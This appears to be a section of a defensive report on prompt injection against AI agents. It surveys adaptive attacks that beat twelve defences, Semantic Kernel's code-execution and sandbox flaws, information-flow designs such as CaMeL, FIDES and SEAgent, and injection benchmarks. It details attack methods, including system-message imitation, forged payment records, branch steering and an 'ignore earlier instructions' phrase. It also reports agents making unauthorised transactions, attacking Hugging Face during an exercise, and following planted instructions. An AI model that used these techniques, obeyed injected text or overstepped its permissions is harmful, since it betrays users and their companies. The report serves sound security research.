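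In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes some text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result, and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers automated this in three ways. One method used the model's gradients to choose changes to the text, another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and the third kept a population of attacks and had a model produce variations on the best. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

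| Approach | Defence | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| Better prompts | Prompt sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Better prompts | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Detectors | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| Detectors | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
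| Detectors | Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Detectors | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden tests | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden tests | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Hidden tests rely on something the attacker doesn't know. DataSentinel gives a model the suspect text and a secret word to repeat, and treats the text as malicious if the model fails to repeat the word. The attacks redefined the user's task while leaving the model able to repeat the word. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, they probably came from an injection. An attacker who knows this can write text that takes effect only in the first run.

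The attacks on the trained models mostly imitated system messages, exploiting the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The detectors failed because the successful texts often looked like routine office policy and showed no sign of trying to override the user. A detector that flagged such text would also flag a lot of genuine mail, and false alarms are already the main problem with detectors.

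Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under conditions that favoured the attacker. They put no limit on computing power, and the attacks on detectors received the detector's confidence score after each try. A 95 percent success rate therefore doesn't mean that 95 of every 100 malicious emails would get through. The tests also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71 percent doesn't make it the best of the twelve. But none of the defences could withstand a determined attacker, which is what the study set out to test. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

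Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. They mainly criticise how detectors are tested, and Wang and colleagues found the same problem in the wider literature. Of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, 14 used automated optimisation, while most defences were still tested against handwritten templates. They ran eight defences themselves, and none was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Checks on the agent's actions enforced strict limits but could triple the cost of a task, and some refused difficult tasks early.

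### A later defence that did better

According to Nasr and colleagues, earlier work on image classifiers suggests that adversarial training gives real robustness only when the attacks improve during training. Guo and colleagues, whose paper Nasr also worked on, followed that approach. But in a study that Help Net Security reported in November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH found that more attacks don't automatically make the training better.

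Researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 cases, and the other copy failed in 11. Forty cases is a small sample, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. This is probably because a tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks.

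The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attacking tool for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, ready-made attacks against the two small models trained this way succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts. The researchers also chose 40 cases in which simple attacks had worked on the unprotected model. Attackers who revised their text over about 250 tries succeeded against the trained models in up to 10 percent of these cases. After training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86 percent.

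This is much better than anything in the table above, though the test was smaller and 250 tries is not many. The check before each action would probably do as little against agent data injection as AlignmentCheck did.

### The disagreement over training

The developers of the largest models can make a good case for training models to resist injections. Attack success rates have fallen quickly, and a model that rarely follows injections makes every other layer of defence more effective. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, describes two such layers: probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. With both on, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic also argues that its tests favour the attacker, because a real outsider usually doesn't know the system they are attacking and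 each failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice.

A second layer adds less protection when the same attacks get past both. Suppose each layer lets 5 percent of attacks through. If the layers fail independently, 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of attacks get past both. If every attack that passes the first also passes the second, 5 percent still get through. Layers that examine different things, such as incoming text and outgoing calls, are more likely to fail independently than two text filters. But a payment that looks routine could pass both checks, and Nasr and colleagues found that combining several guardrails didn't stop their attacks.

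Even a very low rate matters if the attacker can keep trying. At 0.25 percent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

1 − 0.9975²⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Anthropic's point about detection matters because the low rate protects a company only if somebody notices the first 50 failures. David C likewise advises logging failed tool calls, because they may show that an attacker is still refining the attack.

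Language models don't reliably distinguish instructions from data, and David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubts that training can ever fully teach them to. He tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also worries that companies are now adding language models to most applications much as websites once adopted databases. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected them.

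Bhattarai and Vu try to prove that if a system decides what counts as a command only from the text and the model's own computation, some text an attacker could write will pass as a command with a probability above zero. They argue that this is because the classifier works with the same material as the attacker, who can imitate any of it. Their proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion is weaker than it sounds. It would hold even if attacks succeeded one time in a billion, a rate most companies would gladly accept. The theorem does rule out the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives a database.

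The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved, and David C lists training among the ways to make attacks harder. They differ mainly over how much a company should let an agent do when its attack rate is low. According to DIGIT, the NCSC advised companies in 2026 to start with small, clearly defined pilots and to hold back any agent whose actions they can't understand, monitor or contain.

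A more robust model should reduce incidents in the expenses assistant, but that is a poor reason to give the payments subagent back its standing credential.

### Why the model's output needs the same suspicion

If an injection may have influenced the model, it may also have influenced anything the model writes, including the parameters of a tool call. Software that receives this text should treat it as untrusted input. Established defenses apply, including the standard fix for SQL injection, which works here because the receiving program is a database rather than a language model.

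| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Safer handling |
|---|---|---|
| A shell | Punctuation in a value starts a second command | Run a fixed program and pass each value as a separate argument |
| A database | A value changes the structure of the query | Use a parameterised query, and an account that can open only the necessary records |
| A web page | The text contains a script that the visitor's browser runs | Encode the text so that the browser only displays it |

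These methods work only when a developer has written the command, query or page and the model just fills in values. If the model writes the whole query, there is no fixed structure to protect, so the company has to rely on limits around the program, such as a read-only account or a sandbox.

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. The researchers built an agent that searched for hotels. When a user asked about Paris, the model called a search tool with the city as a parameter, and the framework pasted the city into a line of Python, which it ran to filter the records. An injection that controlled the "city" could therefore run code on the machine hosting the agent. In the demonstration, one prompt opened the calculator, a common, harmless way to prove that an attack can run code.

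The framework's developers had added three protections against malicious code. The code had to be a single expression, it couldn't contain any name on a list of dangerous ones, and it ran without Python's built-in functions. The attack got past all three because the malicious code was a valid expression, the list had gaps, and the code could still reach the removed functions through ordinary Python objects. A blocklist works only if its author has thought of every route an attacker could take, which is close to impossible in a language as flexible as Python.

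The fix relies mostly on allowlists. The filter now accepts only safe constructs such as comparisons and arithmetic, calls only approved functions, and can refer only to the record it is checking. Microsoft kept a blocklist as an additional layer. A hotel search arguably doesn't need these protections, since ordinary code could compare two city names without generating any Python.

The second flaw let the model escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel can run the model's code in an isolated container and copy files between the container and the host. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked the file download function as a tool the model could call. Without breaking the container's isolation, the model could then choose where on the host to write a file, including a folder whose programs start automatically at the next login. Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and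 now checks that the destination is in a permitted folder. A similar flaw let the model copy any file on the host, such as a login key, into the sandbox.

Microsoft says to treat every parameter the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package and version 1.71.0 of the .NET package fix the download and search flaws, but updating doesn't reveal whether anyone has already exploited them. For the search flaw, Microsoft recommends working out when each system was vulnerable and checking whether the agent's process started command shells or other unexpected programs during that period.

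Like the host services behind Copilot's sandbox, privileged services on an agent's own machine need to authenticate their callers. In a June follow-up, Microsoft (2026) warned that if an agent can browse untrusted pages and contact these services, a page may be able to reach them through the agent.

### What a schema check catches in a payment request

A schema formally specifies which fields a tool call may contain, the type of each field and the limits on its value. Ordinary software checks each call against the schema and rejects any that doesn't fit. Suppose an employee has approved a 480-dollar hotel bill, and an injection influences the assistant's subsequent call to the payment tool. The schema has a rule for each field in that call.

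| Field | Rule | A value the check rejects | A wrong value it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A number on the supplier list | The name of an unknown hotel | A real supplier that the employee didn't mean to pay |
| Invoice | Eight digits | A sentence | An invoice the company has already paid |
| Amount | 0.01 to 5,000 dollars | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Approval | The letter A and six digits | An empty field | A well-formed reference that doesn't exist |
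| Anything else | Not permitted | A new account number | None |

The check is worth having because it rejects the new account number, the most dangerous part of the planted hotel email, and prevents anyone from hiding a command in a field that should hold digits. But a call with every value from the last column has a valid form. The schema describes only what a payment looks like and contains no information about what the employee wanted.

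Amit (2026), in *From Recon to Free Flights*, illustrates the approval problem with an invented travel agent. As a safeguard, its booking tool requires a transaction number from an earlier payment. An attacker inserts a false payment record into the conversation, and the agent submits its transaction number with a booking request. The number has the right form, but no payment took place. He recommends that the booking system look up the transaction in its own database and refuse the booking if it isn't there. Amit works for Akamai, which sells security products, but this remedy doesn't require one.

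Looking up the number isn't enough, because an attacker could supply a real one from a different purchase. The expenses assistant's one-payment credential works only once and only for the approved supplier, invoice and amount, so the payment system would reject the 4,800-dollar request even though the schema had accepted it.

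## Enforcing security rules outside the model

A schema check can confirm that an account number has the right form, but not whether it came from the company's supplier records or a stranger's email. Ordinary code can check the source too, if the system records where each value came from. Several recent designs keep such records. They assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, so they let the model propose any action and have a separate program decide which actions may follow from which data.

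Bhattarai and Vu divide tool use into three steps. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, with typed parameters. A policy checker that contains no language model then allows or denies the proposal based on the action, its parameters and its context, such as the user's identity and the labels on the data. If the checker allows it, trusted code turns the proposal into a real tool call. This works only if the checker's rules are correct and every tool call goes through the checker, which an agent with an unrestricted shell could bypass.

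### Six patterns with built-in limits

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base the six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, so each pattern makes the agent less flexible.

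| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads anything from outside | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something narrow, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
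| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a second, which has no tools, reads outside text | Falsify the values that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, and ordinary software runs it on the outside data | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Influence any step before the deletion |

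Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate map-reduce with an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads every file and also sends the email, instructions in a malicious file can make it send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. Instructions in a malicious file can then only get that file mistaken for an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a convincing fake.

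The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, allows more varied work. A second model reads the email and might, for example, find an account number and store it in a variable. The planning model can use the variable's name in a tool call but can't see its value. Ordinary software inserts the value when the call runs, so no text from the email reaches the planning model.

### CaMeL attaches permissions to values

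Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning") in 2025. It combines the code-then-execute and dual LLM patterns and adds a check on the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposal to verify CaMeL's plans with temporal logic, explains that this check is necessary because isolation protects the choice of tool calls, but an attacker may still manipulate the data in a correctly chosen call.

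Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant to pay a hotel's latest invoice. CaMeL would handle the request in five steps:

1. The planning model reads only the employee's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the hotel's account and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
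3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools, and stores the answer in a variable.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, listing its sources and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the arguments and their records, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL calls these records capabilities, though they aren't capabilities in Hardy's sense.

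The records can stop leaks that a network restriction would miss. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injection can send sensitive data in a plausible email. CaMeL can block that email because the recipient isn't among the data's permitted readers. The same paper criticises CaMeL's use of Python because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove, before a program runs, where its data will go.

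### FIDES and the label rule

CaMeL's planning model has to write the whole program before the first tool call. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers described in 2025, lets the planner choose one action at a time and see some of the results. In Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, every piece of data has two labels. Its integrity is trusted or untrusted, and its confidentiality is public or secret. When a model or program produces a result z from inputs x and y, the result takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them:

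integrity(z) = min(integrity(x), integrity(y))

confidentiality(z) = max(confidentiality(x), confidentiality(y))

Under the integrity half, copying content must never raise its level of trust. The confidentiality half prevents an agent from turning a secret into public text by summarising it. A more detailed version replaces the label "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If an employee, a manager and the finance department may read one document, and the manager, the finance department and an auditor may read another, only the manager and the finance department may read a summary of both.

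Applied strictly, the rule would stop the expenses assistant from paying anyone once a stranger's email had entered its context. FIDES avoids this by storing any tool output that is less trusted than the current context in a variable and showing the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the same output stay visible.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, for example whether an email includes an invoice. The planner can query an isolated model for an answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can allow a payment that depends on an untrusted yes or no but block one that depends on untrusted free text. A false "yes" could still start an unnecessary payment. The planner can also read the whole variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it is no longer allowed to take consequential actions.

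Two policies provide most of the protection. The first allows a consequential action to run only if the planner chose it in a trusted context, and a stricter version also requires the action's arguments to be trusted. The second allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

### SEAgent checks the path between tools

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces central rules that the programs it controls can't change. It doesn't need a special planner. While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph with a node for each user, agent, tool call and document database, and an arrow wherever information passes between them. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules.

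Each tool has labels for what it acts on (local files, an external service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the operation is. Two more labels cover its output: whether it may contain personal data, and whether it is trusted or "unfiltered". The main rule against indirect injection looks like this, in slightly simplified form:

- **Goal:** deny
- **Path:** tool A → anything → tool B
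- **Rule:** A is external and unfiltered, and B writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity

A rule can also allow the call or have SEAgent ask the user. It can test an argument against a text pattern, for example to check whether an email address belongs to the company. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and allows the call if none applies. When it asks the user, one option is to allow the same path permanently, so "mandatory" rules can gradually acquire exceptions.

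The graph tracks information through any number of agents. This fills a gap that Paul and Nandy identify in the six design patterns, which isolate individual agents but don't deal with one agent's output becoming another's trusted input. SEAgent also clears the agents' context after each request, and if a later request needs an earlier email, it restores the email together with its original source.

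These rules depend on the tools' labels. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model and human annotators label the same 80 tools, and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 for sensitivity. For example, the annotators rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because of the risk of phishing, while o1 rated its sensitivity as low. That difference could determine whether the main rule applies, so Ji and colleagues have a person check the model's labels.

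### One invoice, with two account numbers

Suppose an employee asks the expenses assistant to pay a 420-dollar hotel invoice that arrived by email. The invoice may be genuine, or an attacker may have changed only the hotel's account number, in which case there is no injected instruction to detect.

The employee's request is trusted, and so are the amount and the name of the hotel. The planner's decision to make the payment is also trusted if the planner makes it without reading the email. The email is untrusted, and by the label rule, so is any account number that a model extracts from it. The account number in the company's supplier records is trusted.

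A policy that requires a trusted account number will reject the attacker's number. It will also reject the hotel's real number if that came from the email, because both have the same label. A label records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Changing the plan to take the account number from the supplier records solves this.

| Design | Genuine invoice | Altered account number |
|---|---|---|
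| Fixed plan that takes the account from the email | Pays the hotel | Pays the attacker |
| CaMeL or FIDES, same plan, no rule about arguments | Pays the hotel | Pays the attacker |
| CaMeL or FIDES, same plan, account must be trusted | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |
| CaMeL or FIDES, account comes from supplier records | Pays the hotel | Pays the hotel |
| SEAgent with its published rules | Blocks the payment | Blocks the payment |

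SEAgent blocks both payments because the mail tool is external and unfiltered, and the payment tool is highly sensitive. Taking the account number from the supplier records wouldn't help, because the rule depends on which tools supplied information to the agent, not on which value ended up in the call. The company could change the rule's goal from "deny" to "ask", and an employee would then have to check the number.

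The published rules also have a gap. If the employee saves the invoice to a folder and the assistant reads it from there, the file tool counts as local, so the main rule doesn't apply. None of the other published rules covers this path, so SEAgent would allow the payment to whichever account the file listed. The company would need another rule for files that outsiders may have written.

Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in the table's second row by attacking CaMeL in a simulated smart home. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. Text in the message substituted another ID, so CaMeL carried out the correct plan but gave access to the wrong person. Ji and colleagues don't mention any policy restricting where the ID may come from. Such a policy would have stopped the attack, but it would also have kept the daughter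 out, because the homeowner had told the agent to rely on the message.

### What the tests found

AgentDojo is the most widely used test of these designs. The figures below come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools fixed at the start | Costa and colleagues, May 2025, GPT-4o | 20, compared with 152 without a defence | Not compared here |
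| CaMeL, normal mode | Choi and colleagues, July 2026, GPT-5.2 | 23.1% of data injections | Not compared here |
| CaMeL, strict mode | Choi and colleagues, July 2026, GPT-5.2 | 0% of data injections | 36.5%, compared with 86.5% without a defence |
| FIDES with policies | Costa and colleagues, May 2025, GPT-4o | 0, compared with 152 without a defence | 50%, compared with 84% without a defence |
| SEAgent | Ji and colleagues, January 2026, model not named in the main text | 0%, compared with 39.1% without a defence | Measured on a different benchmark |

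In the first row, the model chose the tools it needed at the start of a task and lost access to all others. This simple variant of the fixed plan stopped most attacks, but an attacker could still misuse the remaining tools.

The percentages for FIDES's ordinary tasks are simple averages over AgentDojo's four settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. A standard agent under the same policies averaged 42 percent, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost usefulness. FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than the standard agent with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with o1, a stronger model.

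FIDES's zero is good evidence that the software enforces its policies, but weak evidence that a company will write the right policies. Costa and colleagues tested their own system, using a single type of attack. They labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the defence had exactly the labels it needed. In a real company, somebody has to decide before any attack arrives which fields outsiders can write to. The policies also didn't check where a call's arguments came from, so they would have let the altered account number through. And the researchers didn't count attacks that only changed the wording of a result.

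SEAgent's result of zero successful attacks also comes from its own designers. The tests used ready-made attacks from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a benchmark with 80 tools, and Ji and colleagues report no adaptive attacks. Rewording an injection shouldn't help an attacker much, since the rules don't depend on its wording. An adaptive attacker would look for a mislabelled tool or a path without a rule, such as the one through the saved invoice. The evidence on attacks between agents consists of case studies.

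Ji and colleagues measured SEAgent's usefulness on API-Bank, a set of tasks that need one or more tools. On tasks with one tool, SEAgent scored 74.7 percent and an unprotected agent scored 70.3 percent. With two tools the scores were 71.3 and 79.3 percent, and with three or more they were 67.9 and 63.4 percent. SEAgent blocked legitimate work in 5.1 percent of the tasks with three or more tools and in none of the others. In a second version of the test, which used SEAgent's memory, it scored 50 percent on two-tool tasks and the unprotected agent scored 74.4 percent. A further test with several agents ran without labels or policies, so it doesn't measure how the rules affect usefulness.

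### What the guarantees leave out

These designs can guarantee that a call which breaks a policy won't run, but the guarantee doesn't cover calls the policy permits, such as a payment based on a false fact. Some of Choi and colleagues' forged records got past CaMeL's normal mode this way. Its strict mode stopped them by also tracking indirect influence, such as an untrusted value that determines which part of the program runs.

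Summaries are another weak point. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize three emails and send the summary to their manager. FIDES can ensure that the summary goes only to the manager. But as Costa and colleagues acknowledge, one of the emails could instruct the isolated model to write an empty summary, or presumably a misleading one. A stricter policy could block any text that depends on untrusted email, but then the assistant couldn't do the task.

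The planner can also make a poor decision without breaking a rule. In one FIDES test, the user told the agent to change a password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner could see the amounts and dates, but the description of the untrusted transaction was hidden in a variable. It treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening the variable. Its context was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change.

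Restricting actions may also do little to reduce an injection's influence on what an agent writes. In Paul and Nandy's six-agent system, the infrastructure let each agent use only the tools for its role. This stopped every attempt they observed to use a tool outside an agent's role. But the success rate of injections through tool results fell only from 43 to 34 percent, presumably because many of those attacks didn't need a forbidden tool.

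FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trusted, so a poisoned description could influence the planner directly. It tracks only explicit data flows, so an observer might still learn something from the order or timing of tool calls. Limits on covert channels therefore remain necessary.

### Whether the cost in usefulness is too high

FIDES completed 50 percent of ordinary tasks in a test where an unprotected agent completed 84 percent, and CaMeL's strict mode completed even fewer. Companies may not accept such a drop. If the assistant doesn't complete half of employees' requests, they will probably ask for the protection to be turned off or use a different assistant.

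Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, reply that these comparisons are unfair. Real agents often ask for a person's approval before consequential actions, but the benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely and give the protected one no way to ask. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of all tasks that an agent completes with at most k approvals per task:

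TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

If an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks without help and another 30 with one or two approvals each, its TCR@0 is 50 percent and its TCR@2 is 80 percent. Earlier studies compared the protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent that had, in effect, unlimited approvals. It is fairer to compare how many interruptions each agent needs to do the same amount of work. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks, because the agent had to ask only when it couldn't show that an action complied with the policy.

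Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid violating them. It completed up to 9 percent more tasks without any approvals than FIDES did, and cut the total number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. On another benchmark, WASP, it needed no approvals, although no task in that benchmark required the planner to choose its actions based on what it read.

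Part of the improvement comes from asking a person to endorse a piece of data rather than approve each action that follows from it. Suppose an email lists ten tasks that each require a consequential action. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, a person has to approve all ten actions. Prudentia can instead ask the person to endorse the email, which makes it trusted, and then carry out all ten without asking again. However, a person who misses an injection in the email has approved whatever it leads to. For the expenses assistant, endorsing a colleague's packing list would be reasonable, but endorsing a supplier's email before a payment would remove the protection where the company needs it most.

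The reply is persuasive about how to count, but several of its authors also designed FIDES. Its experiments included no attacks and assumed that a person would approve every necessary action in a successful task. The results therefore measure convenience but don't show whether people would notice the one request they should refuse.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case because they normally check the screen after every click, which a planner isolated from outside content can't do. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, solve this by having the planner write a program with a branch for each situation it predicts might occur. When the program runs, a quarantined model checks the screen for specific details, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the results determine which branch runs.

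These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models and improved some small open models by up to 19 percent. Foerster and colleagues count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a user who gets only one attempt should expect lower performance. The result shows that the approach is possible on a screen, but losing at least 43 percent of a leading model's performance is still a large loss.

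It also leaves open an attack the researchers call branch steering. An advertisement can contain a fake cookie banner. The quarantined model reports a banner, the program follows its branch for closing banners, and the click opens the attacker's website, even though the program has run exactly as the planner wrote it. A policy on the click is difficult to write because a click is only a pair of coordinates, whereas a call to a payment tool includes a payee and an amount. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the target, but also devised attacks aimed at the weaknesses of each check.

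### Matching the design to the task

Enforcing security rules outside the model can have almost no downside for a fixed workflow. When the assistant pays a hotel, the steps are the same each time, so a developer can write the plan once and have it take the account number from supplier records. A support chatbot that only sends customers to the right page can use the action-selector pattern. CaMeL is worthwhile when employees' requests vary but the planner can still work out the steps from the request alone.

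An agent doing open-ended research can't plan every step in advance, because what it should read next depends on what it has just read. FIDES or a similar design lets the planner read untrusted documents but then prevents it from taking consequential actions. This restriction suits the research subagent, which only has to read and report. The subagent should have no private data in its context, and its report has to keep the untrusted label.

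Coding is the hardest of the three. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match their patterns to ten applications, and they list only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent. A coding agent has to read documentation and bug reports by strangers and then write code that depends on them. Under the label rule, that code is untrusted, however good it looks. The agent can still write and test it in a sandbox without credentials, as long as a person reviews it before it is merged or published. The rule also has to cover less obvious destinations, such as the shared cache in the Cline case. A policy that blocked the flow from a stranger's issue title to that cache would have closed the suspected route to the publishing tokens, if the agent's shell commands had gone through the same check.

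## Testing whether the boundaries hold

A policy protects the expenses assistant only if every tool call goes through the check that enforces it, and the company can find out whether that is true only by attacking its own system. It needs to know, separately for each boundary on its map, whether a stranger's email can cause a money transfer or a leak of private mail, so a general score for resistance to prompt injection doesn't help much.

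### The test procedure

1. Write down the forbidden outcomes in a form that a program can check, such as "money reaches an account that is not in the supplier records".
2. Place test content at every source on the map, including the ones teams tend to forget, such as memory, tool descriptions, file names, logs and subagents' replies.
3. Run each task both with and without the test content.
4. Record every tool call and, from outside the machine that runs the agent, all network traffic.
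5. Tell the testers how the defence works, show them each result, and let them revise their attacks.
6. Repeat the tests after every change of model, tool or permission.

The team should test a copy of the system with invented employees, play money and fake secrets, because a successful attack will do whatever the system lets it do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes strict controls that the company added to its own evaluations after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face during a hacking exercise.

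Runs without an attack matter because agents can reach forbidden outcomes by accident. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Even with a policy on when to ask for confirmation, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 percent of the relevant cases. If the expenses assistant makes the same kind of mistake, a team that has tested it only under attack can't tell which bad payments the attack caused.

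Testers should also test each boundary without the model, for example by sending the payment system a request to pay an unknown account. The refusal comes from ordinary code, so it should be the same every time. A run with the model that ends without a completed violation is harder to interpret, because either the boundary blocked a bad call or the model never made one. The team should count attempted and completed violations separately. If the model attempts many violations and completes none, the boundary is working, but a run with no attempts shows little about it.

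### What AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure

Public benchmarks provide ready-made tasks and attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated settings in which an agent works for a user while an attacker's text waits in an email, a file or a web page. They paired every user task with every attacker's task in the same setting, which gives

40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

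for office work, Slack, travel and banking. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

AgentDojo reports three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code computes all three by checking, for example, whether a simulated account has lost money. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

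*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is a simpler test that combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case begins with a tool result that already contains the attacker's instruction, so the agent doesn't have to find anything. In about half of the cases, the instruction is to do direct harm, such as unlocking a door. In the rest, it is to retrieve private data and then send it to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 retrieved the data in 32.7 percent of these cases and, when it did, sent it to the attacker 97.7 percent of the time. An agent opening the wrong file under attack is therefore a serious warning, even if no data left the system in that run.

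The same study shows why one fixed attack is a poor test. Zhan and colleagues reran every case with a standard phrase added, telling the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The success rate rose from 23.6 to 47 percent against GPT-4 but fell from 11.4 to 3.4 percent against Claude 2. A tester who used only the version with the added phrase would have underestimated the risk with Claude 2 by about a factor of three.

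A fixed set of attacks also becomes less useful over time, because developers learn to block the attacks in it. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks, but many teams run only the ones that come with it. OpenAI has retired two of its own injection tests because recent models almost always pass them, and Anthropic has stopped reporting an outside benchmark for the same reason. Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, withholds part of its attack collection so that those attacks remain useful for later tests.

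Newer benchmarks fill some of the gaps. AgentDyn, one of the tests in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some of its outside text contains helpful instructions, so an agent can't do well by ignoring all of it. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), WASP places injections in realistic web tasks and scores partial progress separately from a completed attack.

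Tests of several agents together are less developed. AgentLeak measures what agents disclose to each other, but it mainly covers unnecessary disclosure. In a test by OpenAI, an agent with a browsing task could find a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol used the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent, while GPT-6 Astra used it in 27 percent and never followed the instructions. OpenAI says its measurements don't yet cover communication between agents that work for the same user in the same harness. The expenses assistant's agents work this way, so the company has to write its own tests for them.

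### How new attacks raised the success rate from 11 to 81 percent

In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST, measured how much a fixed attack set can miss. CAISI ran AgentDojo on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11 percent of cases.

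Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the office tasks and tested them on the rest, so the attacks couldn't depend on details of the test tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. Attacks developed on the office tasks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an outsider may not need to know much about a company's system. The model is old, but the experiment is a good reason to distrust a low success rate when the attacks weren't adapted to the model.

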